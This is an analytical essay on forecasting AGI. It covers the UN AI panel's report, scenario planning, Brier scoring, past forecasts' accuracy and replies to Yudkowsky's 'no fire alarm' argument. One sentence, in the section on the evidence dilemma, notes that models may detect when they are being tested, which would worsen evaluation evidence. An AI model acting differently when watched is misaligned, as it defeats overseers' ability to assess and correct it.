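The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and approved its 40 members in February 2026. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Two members are from the United States, though. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel, and two of the international report's senior advisers are also members.

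The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, published in July 2026, represents a "broad consensus", meaning that panel members agree with the findings in general but need not endorse every point. Like Bengio's team, the panel avoids recommending particular policies. Its mandate also excludes military AI, the subject that led the US Department of Defense to consult JASON.

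The panel describes a single path and divides it into three stages:

- In the short term, models grow larger, reasoning models become mainstream and early agents handle real tasks.
- In the medium term, AI learns to reason about causes, agents work in coordinated networks and robots become part of the same systems.
- In the long term, agents improve themselves and the technology accelerates exponentially.

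The panel gives no dates for these stages. Bengio and colleagues described reasoning models as mainstream in February, five months before the panel placed this development in the short term. The panel is more definite about direction than the OECD, since its path includes no plateau. But "long term" could mean five years or fifty years, so a government can't use it to decide when to prepare.

The panel is more precise about AI's recent progress, which it says "has not slowed down" and may be accelerating. On an index that combines about 40 benchmarks, the best models gained 15.3 points per year after April 2024, compared with 8.1 before. The best score on FrontierMath reached 88% in 2026. In the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, experts had given even odds that AI would reach 75% on the benchmark's undergraduate-level problems by 2030.

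The panel lists productivity, jobs and biological misuse among the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. It does not list the arrival of AGI, although that is one of the least settled questions about AI. The first comprehensive report, due in 2027 according to a United Nations press release (2026), could add it.

### What scenarios can do without probabilities

Survey results often make experts seem to know more than they do, because newspapers can quote a median such as 2047 without mentioning that a change of wording moved it by 69 years. Scenarios avoid this problem. Hobbs and colleagues found that experts had little confidence in their own predictions, so precise percentages might also have misled readers.

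Planners can also use scenarios without knowing which is most likely. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) reports that the UK's Government Office for Science published five scenarios in 2026, ranging from slowing progress to a take-off. The office's *AI Scenarios 2030* describes them as tools for testing policy and a shared baseline for departments. For example, an education ministry could test a ten-year plan to train more programmers against each scenario. If the plan did badly in two of them, the ministry could make the courses broader or easier to cancel.

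Scenarios also allow people who disagree about the probability of human-level AI by 2030 to agree that it is plausible. This matters for a report with nominees from both China and the European Union, and advisers with opposite expectations of AI. If Bengio had insisted on a common forecast, some contributors might have left, and the report would have lost much of its authority with governments.

### What a planner loses

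A policy is harder to judge when it costs money in every scenario but helps in only one. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million and would prevent $1 billion of damage, but only if AI progress accelerates sharply. It is worth buying if the chance of acceleration is above 10%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, AI experts put the chance of such an acceleration at 20% and superforecasters put it at 8%. Because these estimates fall on either side of the threshold, a ministry using them would need to investigate why the two groups disagree.

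If the safeguard cost only $20 million, the threshold would be 2%, and both forecasts would justify buying it. Rough probabilities are often good enough for a decision, but the word "plausible" would not be enough to decide either case.

Great uncertainty is also a weak reason to leave probabilities out, since probabilities express uncertainty. An expert who knew almost nothing about the future of AI could give each of the four scenarios 25%. Someone who shared the OECD experts' general leaning might give the middle two 35% each and the extremes 15% each. Even these rough numbers would be more informative than giving all four scenarios the same label.

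The OECD could have included probabilities without requiring the experts to agree on them, by printing each expert's figures next to the scenarios. The figures would have shown how much the experts disagreed, as surveys do, and the scenarios would have explained what they were forecasting.

Conditional forecasts are another way to combine the two methods. The UN panel cites a study in which economists, AI researchers and superforecasters estimated AI's effect on productivity in the United States. The median economist expected AI to add 1.2 percentage points a year by 2030, or 1.9 to 2.0 in a scenario of rapid AI progress. Most of the disagreement was within scenarios, about how the economy would absorb a given level of AI. A government that knew which scenario was coming would still need forecasts of its effects.

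### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues say their report is meant to help with what they call the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks accumulates slowly. Governments that act early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

AI companies faced a version of this dilemma in 2025. Before releasing new models, several of them tested whether the models could help a novice develop biological weapons. The tests did not show that they could, but did not rule it out either, so the companies added safeguards. This risked some unnecessary work and some refusals of legitimate questions from biologists, but if the danger was real, proof might not have come until there was an attack.

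The UN panel describes the same dilemma but puts more weight on the danger of waiting. Its members warn that good evidence may come too late to act on. Unlike the panel, UN Secretary-General António Guterres is free to recommend policy, and at the launch of its report he told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

More frequent reports can shorten the delay between a discovery and a government's response. That is the purpose of the Key Updates and of the UN panel's planned briefs on particular subjects. But more frequent reports cannot help if the evidence itself gets worse, as it may when models can detect that they are being tested.

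Governments could also decide in advance what evidence would make them act. Bengio and colleagues recommend monitoring performance on real-world tasks, the rate of algorithmic innovation and the appearance of new kinds of ability, but they do not say at what level any of these would make one scenario more likely than another. Without such levels, officials can only start debating what a striking new result means after it appears.

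## How accurate past assessments have been

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI, but many related forecasts can now be checked. Some famous early predictions about AI were far too optimistic. Forecasters who considered AI in 2022 greatly underestimated its progress, and several who wrote in 2024 and 2025 have so far overestimated it.

### How to score a forecast

Forecasters are *calibrated* if events happen as often as their probabilities imply. For example, about one in five of the events they give a 20% chance should happen. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that anyone can achieve calibration by giving 50% to a series of coin tosses. To be useful, a forecaster must also give high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't.

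The *Brier score* rewards both. For a yes-or-no question it is

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident mistake scores 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose Ines gives an event a 5% chance, Omar gives it 40%, and it happens. Ines scores (0.05 − 1)², or about 0.90, and Omar scores 0.36. Omar does much better, although he also thought the event unlikely. If the event had not happened, Ines would have scored 0.0025 and Omar 0.16.

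One event can't show whether Ines or Omar is the better forecaster, because events with a true chance of 5% happen one time in 20. If they gave the same answers to 20 similar questions and only one event happened, Ines would have the better average score, 0.05 to Omar's 0.17. Omar would score better only if at least five of the 20 events happened.

The Brier score also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes the chance is q but reports p can expect a score of

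q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first term depends on the report, and it is smallest when p equals q, so exaggeration doesn't pay.

Most assessments of AGI can't be given a Brier score, because they lack a probability, a deadline or a clear event. Open Philanthropy gives the example of a 1964 forecast that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear whether Deep Blue counts as one.

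### Early predictions about AI

In 1957, Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would beat the best human chess player within ten years. The prediction was easy to check, and it came true 30 years late. But people retell the story because Simon was wrong, and they would not be retelling it about a colleague who had correctly said "not within ten years." The story shows that a leading expert can be badly overconfident, but not how often experts are.

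*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) draws on a systematic collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, for instance by taking the middle of a range. The dates were often 50 years apart, so many of them had to be badly wrong regardless of when, or whether, human-level AI arrives.

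The most common prediction was that human-level AI was about 20 years away. Of the 95 predictions, 34 gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead, and the 15 that had already failed showed a similar pattern. A date that far ahead is near enough to make the work seem important but too distant to be checked during the predictor's current job. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

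Armstrong and Sotala's most striking conclusion, that experts predicted no differently from non-experts, came from a spreadsheet error. Katja Grace explained the mistake in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, and both agreed with her. The two had apparently read a column headed "expert authority" as a list of experts, when it recorded how each person had reached a prediction. As a result, Ray Kurzweil and four others appeared in both groups.

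Armstrong sorted the predictions by profession. Among people working on AGI, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. The samples are small and most of the predicted dates had not yet passed, so nobody could say which group was more accurate.

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, again judged expert timelines unreliable and called for wider uncertainty. The wide disagreement among predictions supports that advice even without the faulty comparison, but it doesn't justify assuming that AGI is far away. Published predictions probably lean early, as AI Impacts notes, because optimists are more likely to enter the field and to get their predictions published. That is a reason to discount a bold date in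 a magazine, but it is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

### Technology forecasts beyond ten years

The National Science and Technology Council cited the review of 95 predictions in a 2016 footnote, next to a broader claim that technology forecasts beyond ten years were "rarely better than coin-flips". The broader claim came from a 2012 study by Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group, a consultancy, for the Pentagon office that later commissioned JASON's report on AI.

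According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), Mullins's team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them. Forecasts made with six of the eight methods did better than random guesses, and short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones.

The comparison with coin tosses can mislead, because a success rate below 50% could still be much better than picking a year at random. In a follow-up study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) counted a forecast as successful if the event occurred within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. A 20-year forecast made in 1980 therefore had to come true between 1994 and 2006.

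The follow-up covered forecasts of at least ten years about technology, population, the economy and other subjects. Of the ten-year forecasts, 34% succeeded, compared with 33% of those for 11 to 20 years and 36% of the longer ones. By Mullins's test, all three groups beat uninformed guesses. Accuracy didn't fall as forecasts got longer, partly because the scoring rule allowed a 30-year forecast an 18-year window and a ten-year forecast only six years. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the follow-up, was not convinced by the way either this study or the earlier research modeled random guessing. It is therefore doubtful that anyone has shown long-range forecasts to be better or worse than chance.

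The forecasting method made more difference. Forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time and forecasts based on expert opinion 16%, although nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND study. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen and quantitative methods were best at predicting when, a pattern that Simon's prediction fits.

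Some long-range forecasts have done well. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* examines 100 forecasts that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made in 1967 for the rest of the century. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, but no more than half were correct in any other field. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* reports an average accuracy of 0.76 for forecasts that several writers made in the 1990s about weapons and equipment in 2020.

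The council warned in its footnote that forecasting AI would be difficult. The warning applies equally to the council's own judgement that AGI was "very unlikely" within 20 years, which was a long-range forecast based on expert opinion. The evidence did not favour later dates either, since Fye and colleagues found that technology forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early.

### What forecasters expected in 2022

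The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives a much cleaner test, because participants gave probabilities in answer to precise questions. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the 80 superforecasters and 89 experts who took part stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. Four of those 38 concerned AI's performance on tests and prizes.

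| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

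Treated as four yes-or-no questions, these forecasts give the superforecasters an average Brier score of 0.82 and the experts 0.58. Always answering 50% would have scored better, at 0.25. The calculation is harsh on both groups because it includes only outcomes that occurred, and both would have scored well on unlikely outcomes that did not occur.

The four questions also provide less evidence than they seem to, because the rapid improvement of large language models drove all four outcomes. The superforecasters made one large mistake about the pace of AI, and it affected all four forecasts. Their probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four outcomes would occur, but only if the questions were independent.

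The experts did better on AI, perhaps because they knew more about it, or because experts may tend to expect fast progress in their own field and AI did progress quickly. On two climate questions, the experts also expected more progress than the superforecasters did, but they were less accurate. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, and the experts' median was further off.

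Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the questions with known answers. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute says the rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events or quantities that change slowly.

The AI Impacts surveys contain similar underestimates. 80,000 Hours noted that the researchers surveyed in 2022 expected AI to write simple Python programs in about 2027, and that models could definitely do so by 2024. In 2016, however, respondents expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker within about six years, and no robot could do that by 2022.

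Forecasts made after ChatGPT have also been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's current expert panel gave a median forecast for 2030 on a hard programming benchmark, and models have already matched it, at least on one set of the benchmark's problems. Models have also passed experts' median forecast for FrontierMath. Results should exceed a calibrated median half the time, so two cases are weak evidence. However, a median forecast for 2030 should not usually be reached within a year.

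### Forecasts that proved too fast

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research at a leading company during 2027. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had written another scenario in 2021. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who helped write "AI 2027", called the 2021 scenario a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years.

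AI Futures Project has since graded its own forecast, "AI 2027". *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on the forecast's quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace. One reason for the shortfall was that the group had overestimated how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025. It made that estimate before METR published a study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

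In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the August estimate at 70–90%. This doesn't clearly show that AI sped up, because they had also dropped some older predictions from the comparison. They reported that their largest numerical error was about public attention to AI, and China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described.

News reports made the group's revisions look larger than they were. Its *mode*, the single most likely year, was 2027, and its median was later. Suppose the chance of AGI is 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 8% in 2030 and less in each later year. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the total passes 50%. AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the *Guardian* and other newspapers had compared the old mode with new medians, which makes a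 forecast seem to move later even if nobody has changed their mind.

Eli Lifland's experience supports allowing for unknown errors in a model. When the group wrote "AI 2027", its model forecast a superhuman coder in December 2028, but Lifland distrusted the model and set a personal median of 2030. Lifland now thinks 2030 was the better forecast. Brendan Halstead, the third author of the August update, made a similar adjustment. The model gave a 70% chance that by January 2030 a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding, and Halstead gives 60%.

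It will be possible to score Halstead's forecast, but the group now assumes that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If a government slowed development, a missed date would not count against the forecast.

Other forecasts were also too optimistic in some respects. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasters overestimated that year's results. A writer for Planned Obsolescence made predictions in December 2024 that were somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks but much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" overestimated revenue. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* compares the essay's rough projection of about $100 billion a year with a most generous estimate of $60 billion in March 2026.

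Anthropic expected "powerful AI" by early 2027, a much bolder prediction that can soon be checked. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave it about a 6% chance, using its own precise definition.

### Whether short-range accuracy carries over to AGI

The people who best predicted benchmark scores may not give the best dates for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' short-range accuracy with their views on long-term risks to humanity and found correlations close to zero. Good short-range forecasters did not share a distinctive view of the long-term future, so nobody can yet use their record to decide whose view to adopt. The comparison concerned risks rather than dates for AGI, but the same problem arises with dates.

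Epoch AI reports that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. But two forecasters can agree about every future score and still disagree about AGI, because one thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards it. Even a perfect record of predicting scores would not show which of them is right. Epoch AI sees this disagreement over benchmarks as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, a start-up that Ege Erdil co-founded.

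Practice may not make AGI forecasts more accurate. Armstrong and Sotala point out that experts judge well when they get quick feedback, as weather forecasters do every day. People who forecast AGI have never had any feedback, although those who forecast benchmark scores now get it within months.

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish between progress that comes from sustained work and progress that needs a new insight, which is much harder to predict. In 2012 they gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of the second kind, noting that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem. Benchmark scores have risen largely with computing power and engineering effort. If AGI requires an unknown method for learning on the job, a good record of forecasting benchmark scores may be little help in predicting when someone will find that method.

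Even if AGI arrives, people might not agree on a date against which to score forecasts. The tournament dealt with this by asking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Using a single judge guarantees an answer, but forecasters then have to predict Bostrom's opinion as well as the technology. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If Bostrom affirms that AGI exists by then, their Brier scores will be 0.98 and 0.83, clearly better for the experts. If he doesn't, the scores will be 0.0001 and 0.0081, which would barely separate the two groups.

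### Learning from evidence or following the crowd

Since 2022, many published dates for AGI have moved earlier. The benchmark results justified some of this. Suppose that in 2022 a forecaster gave a 20% chance that AI was on a fast path and an 80% chance that it was on a slow one. Suppose also that the results had a 40% chance of occurring on the fast path and 10% on the slow one. The probability of the fast path should then rise to

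(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 50%

If AGI by 2035 has a 50% chance on the fast path and a 10% chance on the slow one, raising the probability of the fast path from 20% to 50% should raise the overall probability of AGI by 2035 from 18% to 30%. Someone who went from 18% to 70% would need further evidence, or may have been influenced by other people's predicted dates. Anyone who thinks benchmarks have no bearing on AGI should not have changed their estimate.

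Following other forecasters can be sensible, since the group's median forecast in the tournament was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But that advantage depends on people making different mistakes. If everyone moves towards the same few prominent forecasts, the median reflects fewer independent opinions and becomes less accurate, although the growing agreement makes it look more reliable.

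Forecasters can be judged partly by the direction of their revisions. If they use evidence well, nobody should be able to predict which way they will move next, because they would already have allowed for any change they could foresee. Predicted AGI dates that move earlier every year suggest that forecasters are reacting too slowly, copying one another, or both. Kokotajlo and Lifland have moved their dates in both directions, which is a good sign, but two people can't represent the field.

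The timing of a revised forecast could also help show whether the forecaster learned something or imitated others. A revision looks more like learning if it follows test results and more like imitation if it follows a famous person's announcement, but results and announcements often come in the same week. Later accuracy is a better guide. If the people who moved their dates most in 2023 had learned something, they should have done better than others on scored questions about 2024 and 2025.

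The Forecasting Research Institute could check whether experts change their dates because of new test results or because they imitate other forecasters, since its current panel keeps the same members over time. It could show a randomly chosen half of the panel only the latest test results, and the other half only the panel's latest median date. If the second half moved its dates as far as the first, imitation could plausibly explain much of the shift since 2022.

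## Whether experts would recognise the approach of AGI in time

A government that distrusts forecasts of AGI might wait for a clear sign that it is coming. This plan works only if experts agree that they have seen such a sign, and if the *lead time* between that recognition and AGI's arrival is long enough. In his 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that experts would not reach such agreement. The essay became one of the best-known replies to experts who say AGI is far off.

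Yudkowsky claimed that every hint of AGI's approach would be open to dispute. He did not claim that there would be no hints, or that he knew AGI was near. People dislike looking alarmed, and even leading scientists have thought an invention decades away shortly before it worked. Outsiders know less than the leading project does, and experts judge the remaining distance by how hard the work feels with their current tools. He therefore expected the field to stay about as uncertain as it was in 2017 until AGI was very near.

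### The smoke-filled room

The fire alarm in the title comes from Yudkowsky's reading of a psychology experiment. *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latané and Darley, 1968) studied whether people react more slowly to danger when others are present. Participants filled in a questionnaire in a small room. According to a textbook from the college CNM, the experimenters released white smoke through a vent after a few minutes and watched through a one-way mirror as it filled the room. The online essay *Bystander Apathy* gives the results.

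| People in the room | How often anyone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One participant | 75% |
| Three participants | 38% (three groups out of eight) |
| One participant and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% |

If three people each had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke and ignored one another, at least one would report it 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). Eight groups is a small sample, but luck can't plausibly explain the gap between 98% and 38%.

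Yudkowsky argues that people in a room filling with smoke may fail to react because each tries to look calm while checking whether the others are worried, so everyone appears calm. He thinks a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially safe to leave. Most alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, yet people find it easier to act on the alarm. He thinks AI researchers already have reason to worry about AGI but will get no equivalent signal that makes it socially safe to act.

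The experiment shows that groups can underreact, but not that embarrassment is the reason. Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, points out in a reply (2021) that Latané and Darley instead favoured the explanation that calm companions lead people to think the smoke is harmless. Participants who stayed said they had taken it for steam, air-conditioning vapour or even a "truth gas". In an earlier experiment by the same psychologists, people who overheard a seizure were slower to help if they thought others could hear it too, even though nobody could see how they reacted.

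The two explanations have different consequences for AI. If researchers are hiding their worry, an event that made worry respectable would lead them to express it. If their colleagues' calm has persuaded them that AGI is far off, they would also need better evidence to change their minds.

### The Wright brothers and Fermi

Yudkowsky points out that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901, two years before they flew, that powered flight was 50 years away. He also cites the physicist Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he supervised the first one.

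Wilbur Wright told the story himself in a 1908 speech in France, as a joke at his own expense, and said he had avoided predictions ever since. He had made the prediction after a disappointing season of glider trials. The brothers then tested wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel, and their 1902 glider flew under good control. So more than a year before the first powered flight, Wilbur had strong grounds for predicting a much earlier date.

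Fermi's forecast comes from the physicist Leo Szilard, who recalled visiting him with their colleague Isidor Rabi. Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", and when Rabi asked what that meant, he said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if people may die of it. Yudkowsky's "90% confidence" describes the same forecast but makes Fermi sound more dismissive than he was.

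Physicists also knew which measurement would settle Fermi's doubt. A chain reaction is possible only if each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others, and by the spring of 1939 teams in Paris and New York had detected those neutrons. Some physicists acted on this sign while still unsure that a bomb was feasible, and Szilard helped draft Einstein's warning letter to President Roosevelt that summer. The detection came more than three and a half years before Fermi's reactor started in December 1942.

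Yudkowsky also picked both cases because the invention arrived soon after the remark, so they can't support his claim that key developments "very often" seem decades away five years before they appear. Experts have made the opposite mistake too. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted controlled fusion power within two decades, and Herbert Simon was similarly too optimistic about computer chess. Fye and colleagues found technology forecasts about as likely to be too late as too early.

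The examples of Wright and Fermi better support a narrower claim in the essay, that not seeing how to do something feels much the same two years before the solution as 50 years before. Wright knew as much about flying machines as almost anyone alive, and in 1901 he still couldn't tell the difference. But for both men, that feeling ended well before the invention, when somebody made the right measurement.

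### What outsiders can't see

When something is invented depends on the people who know most about it. In 1942 a typical physicist did not know that a reactor was being built under the stands of a Chicago sports ground. Likewise, a typical AI researcher's inability to see how to build AGI is weak evidence about whether the best project can build it.

Sarah Constantin, who then worked on applications of AI and expected AGI later than Yudkowsky did, agreed that there would be no fire alarm but replied that absence of evidence is still weak evidence of absence. A secret laboratory could always be far ahead, but people who act on mere possibilities can be talked into almost anything. Constantin also found new research papers disappointing about as often as impressive. That mix would be surprising if hidden work were far more advanced than published work, unless companies were unusually good at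 concealing their best results.

How far silence should reassure people depends on how much a secret project would leak. Suppose an outsider gives a 10% chance that some project is within two years of AGI. Suppose also that outsiders would see no signs in 40% of such cases, and in 90% of cases where no project is that close. After seeing no signs, the outsider should lower the probability to

(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 5%

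If a project that close would stay hidden 85% of the time, the probability falls only to about 9.5%, so silence provides almost no reassurance, unlike in the first case.

Today's AI companies are much less secretive than the wartime atomic project. They hold back their strongest models for a while, and the OpenAI model that proved the Navier–Stokes result was more capable than the one on sale. But they compete for customers, investors and staff, which gives them strong reasons to publicise what they can do. Outsiders are probably only months behind. That delay matters more when progress is fast. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, someone whose information is six months old will underestimate the longest task AI can do by a factor of about three.

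### How hard the work feels

Yudkowsky read many articles in which leading researchers explained why AGI was far off. They usually said that they did not know how to build it, that getting even modest results from current systems was painfully hard, and that those systems still lacked common sense.

He objected that tools improve, so researchers finding their current work painful doesn't show that AGI is far away. He guessed, based on an informal Twitter poll, that one graduate student in 2017 could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier. People at the frontier don't notice their work getting easier because they move on to harder problems, so AGI's builders would still be struggling two years before it arrived.

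The physicist Ernest Rutherford made this kind of mistake in 1933, when he called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine". Yudkowsky describes this as a remark about fission, but nobody discovered fission until 1938. Rutherford was talking about firing particles at atoms one by one. He was right that this would never produce more energy than it used, but wrong to judge all future methods by it.

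This part of the essay has held up well, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. But it answers only experts who argue that AGI is far off because the work is difficult. It doesn't address the argument that AI lacks a particular ability, such as learning on the job, that nobody knows how to give it.

Yudkowsky also argued that most people who called AGI distant had no model of AI progress. At a conference where a panel of prominent researchers agreed AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive feat they were very confident AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, two answered tentatively. One said a robot would not be able to empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other said AI would not reach 80–90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a machine can tell what a pronoun refers to. For example, in "the trophy doesn't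 fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy.

Mowshowitz (2017), in *Seek Fair Expectations of Others' Models*, accepts that there will be no fire alarm but thinks the panelists' silence proved very little. Even someone with an excellent model of AI would need time to decide what "very confident" meant, search through every feat AI might fail at and pick the least impressive one. The panelists also had little to gain from answering and would look foolish if they were wrong. Demis Hassabis was in the room, and his company might have taken any answer as a challenge.

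Both answers proved sensible. Two years later, no robot could reliably empty a dishwasher, and the best Winograd scores were only a little above 70%. But language models passed 90% before the end of 2019, so the Winograd prediction was out of date within about another year.

Mowshowitz also denies that a long-range view has to come with short-range predictions. For someone who believes that AGI needs an entirely different method, another success for current methods is better evidence about the task than about how far away AGI is. A reader replied that a model which treats every success as proof that the task was easy could never be proved wrong. That is a fair complaint about people who won't say what would change their minds, but not about someone who names a missing ability in advance, because that claim can be tested.

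### Why AGI could seem 20 years away until it arrives

In another reply to Yudkowsky, a reader compared the wait for AGI to rolling a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up. Let E be the expected number of rolls. The next roll always adds one to the count, and 19 times out of 20 it fails and the wait starts again:

E = 1 + (19/20) × E, so E = 20

Each roll of the die has a 1 in 20 chance of success, regardless of earlier rolls, so after 50 failures the expected wait is still 20 rolls. If each roll represents a year, a perfectly rational forecaster says "20 years" every year, including the last. The chance of waiting more than n further years is always (19/20)ⁿ, which first falls below one half at n = 14, so the median forecast stays at 14 years.

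Each year, the forecaster's expected date has a 19 in 20 chance of moving one year later and a 1 in 20 chance of moving 19 years earlier. These balance exactly, so nobody can profit on average by betting on the direction of the next revision. The forecaster therefore isn't failing to learn from experience.

Statisticians call this a *constant hazard*, meaning that if the event has not happened yet, its chance of happening in the next year never changes. This is a reasonable model of an invention that depends on one insight, with no partial results on the way. It fits the Human Genome Project poorly, because the project's scientists could count how much of the genome they had sequenced and how much was left. The project started in 1990 with a 15-year plan and finished in 2003.

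AGI could resemble either. Suppose it requires five discoveries, and researchers have a 1 in 4 chance each year of making the next one. The expected wait starts at 20 years, as with the die, but falls to 16 after the first discovery and to 4 after the fourth. Anyone counting the discoveries would have an average of four years' warning after the fourth.

Suppose instead that nobody knows how many discoveries are needed, and that each one has a 1 in 5 chance of being the last. With a 1 in 4 chance of a discovery each year, the chance of AGI in any year is 1/4 × 1/5, or 1 in 20. The expected wait is again 20 years, and it stays there however many discoveries people make. Progress therefore warns people that AGI is near only if they know roughly how many discoveries are left. Yudkowsky held a similar view of the uncertainty, writing that after the next breakthrough, researchers still wouldn't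 know how many more they needed.

A rational forecaster can even move the predicted date back just before success. Suppose a forecaster is waiting for a die to land on 1, doesn't know whether it has 5 sides or 50, and considers both equally likely. The chance of a 1 on the first roll is 11%. After ten failures, the 50-sided die is much more likely, and the chance of a 1 on the next roll has fallen to about 4%. If the die has 5 sides after all, the forecaster has become more pessimistic for good reasons, even though a 1 is likely to come up soon. Something like this may have happened to the many researchers who gave up on neural networks before the networks began to work.

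METR's time horizons show that AI's progress in software builds from year to year, with each year's models able to do longer tasks than the last. But if the remaining obstacle to AGI is a new method of learning on the job, the chance of discovering it could be the same every year, even while every measured trend continued smoothly.

### How people come to act without an alarm

Grace is agnostic about whether AI will produce a fire alarm, and argues that people rarely need one. Even real fire alarms often fail to make people leave. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a participant sitting with calm actors stayed put while a smoke alarm rang. In 1979, ten people died in a fire at a Woolworths in Manchester, all in the restaurant, where some customers had wanted to finish their meals. When alarms do work, Grace thinks it is often because they wake people up, make an unbearable noise or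 are backed by an authority such as a school.

Groups more often respond to danger by escalating gradually. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another says yes, and a third goes to look, with each step making the next less embarrassing. Grace's examples from public life include the 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA, which followed growing concern among a few scientists, with others opposed until the end. In another example, several countries banned the chemicals that damage the ozone layer after a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which followed warnings from smaller groups.

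These cases are a good answer to the idea that people won't act until there is an unmistakable signal. But Grace picked cases in which people did act, just as Yudkowsky picked inventions that surprised their inventors. Escalation can also be slow. In the ozone case, chemists published their warning in 1974, but governments did not agree on a worldwide treaty until 1987, even though the chemicals were easy to identify and the harm was measurable. If people have much less than 13 years to respond to AGI, the process could work as Grace describes and still finish too late. In a footnote, Grace suspects that it will finish too late for AI.

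### What has happened since 2017

Yudkowsky imagined that shortly before AGI, when only the last piece was missing, sceptics would still be pointing out that AI was not writing computer science papers or holding "a truly sensible conversation with a human". ChatGPT made sensible conversation commonplace in 2022, and AI systems have since produced original mathematical proofs. He also predicted that experts would be impressed by an AI's conversation only when it was already an AGI. Experts were impressed in 2022, but by the stricter definitions AGI had still not arrived four years later.

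He has been right so far that the signs would not settle the argument. In autumn 2026, prominent people still disagreed about whether AGI had already arrived, was two or three years away, or was more than a decade off.

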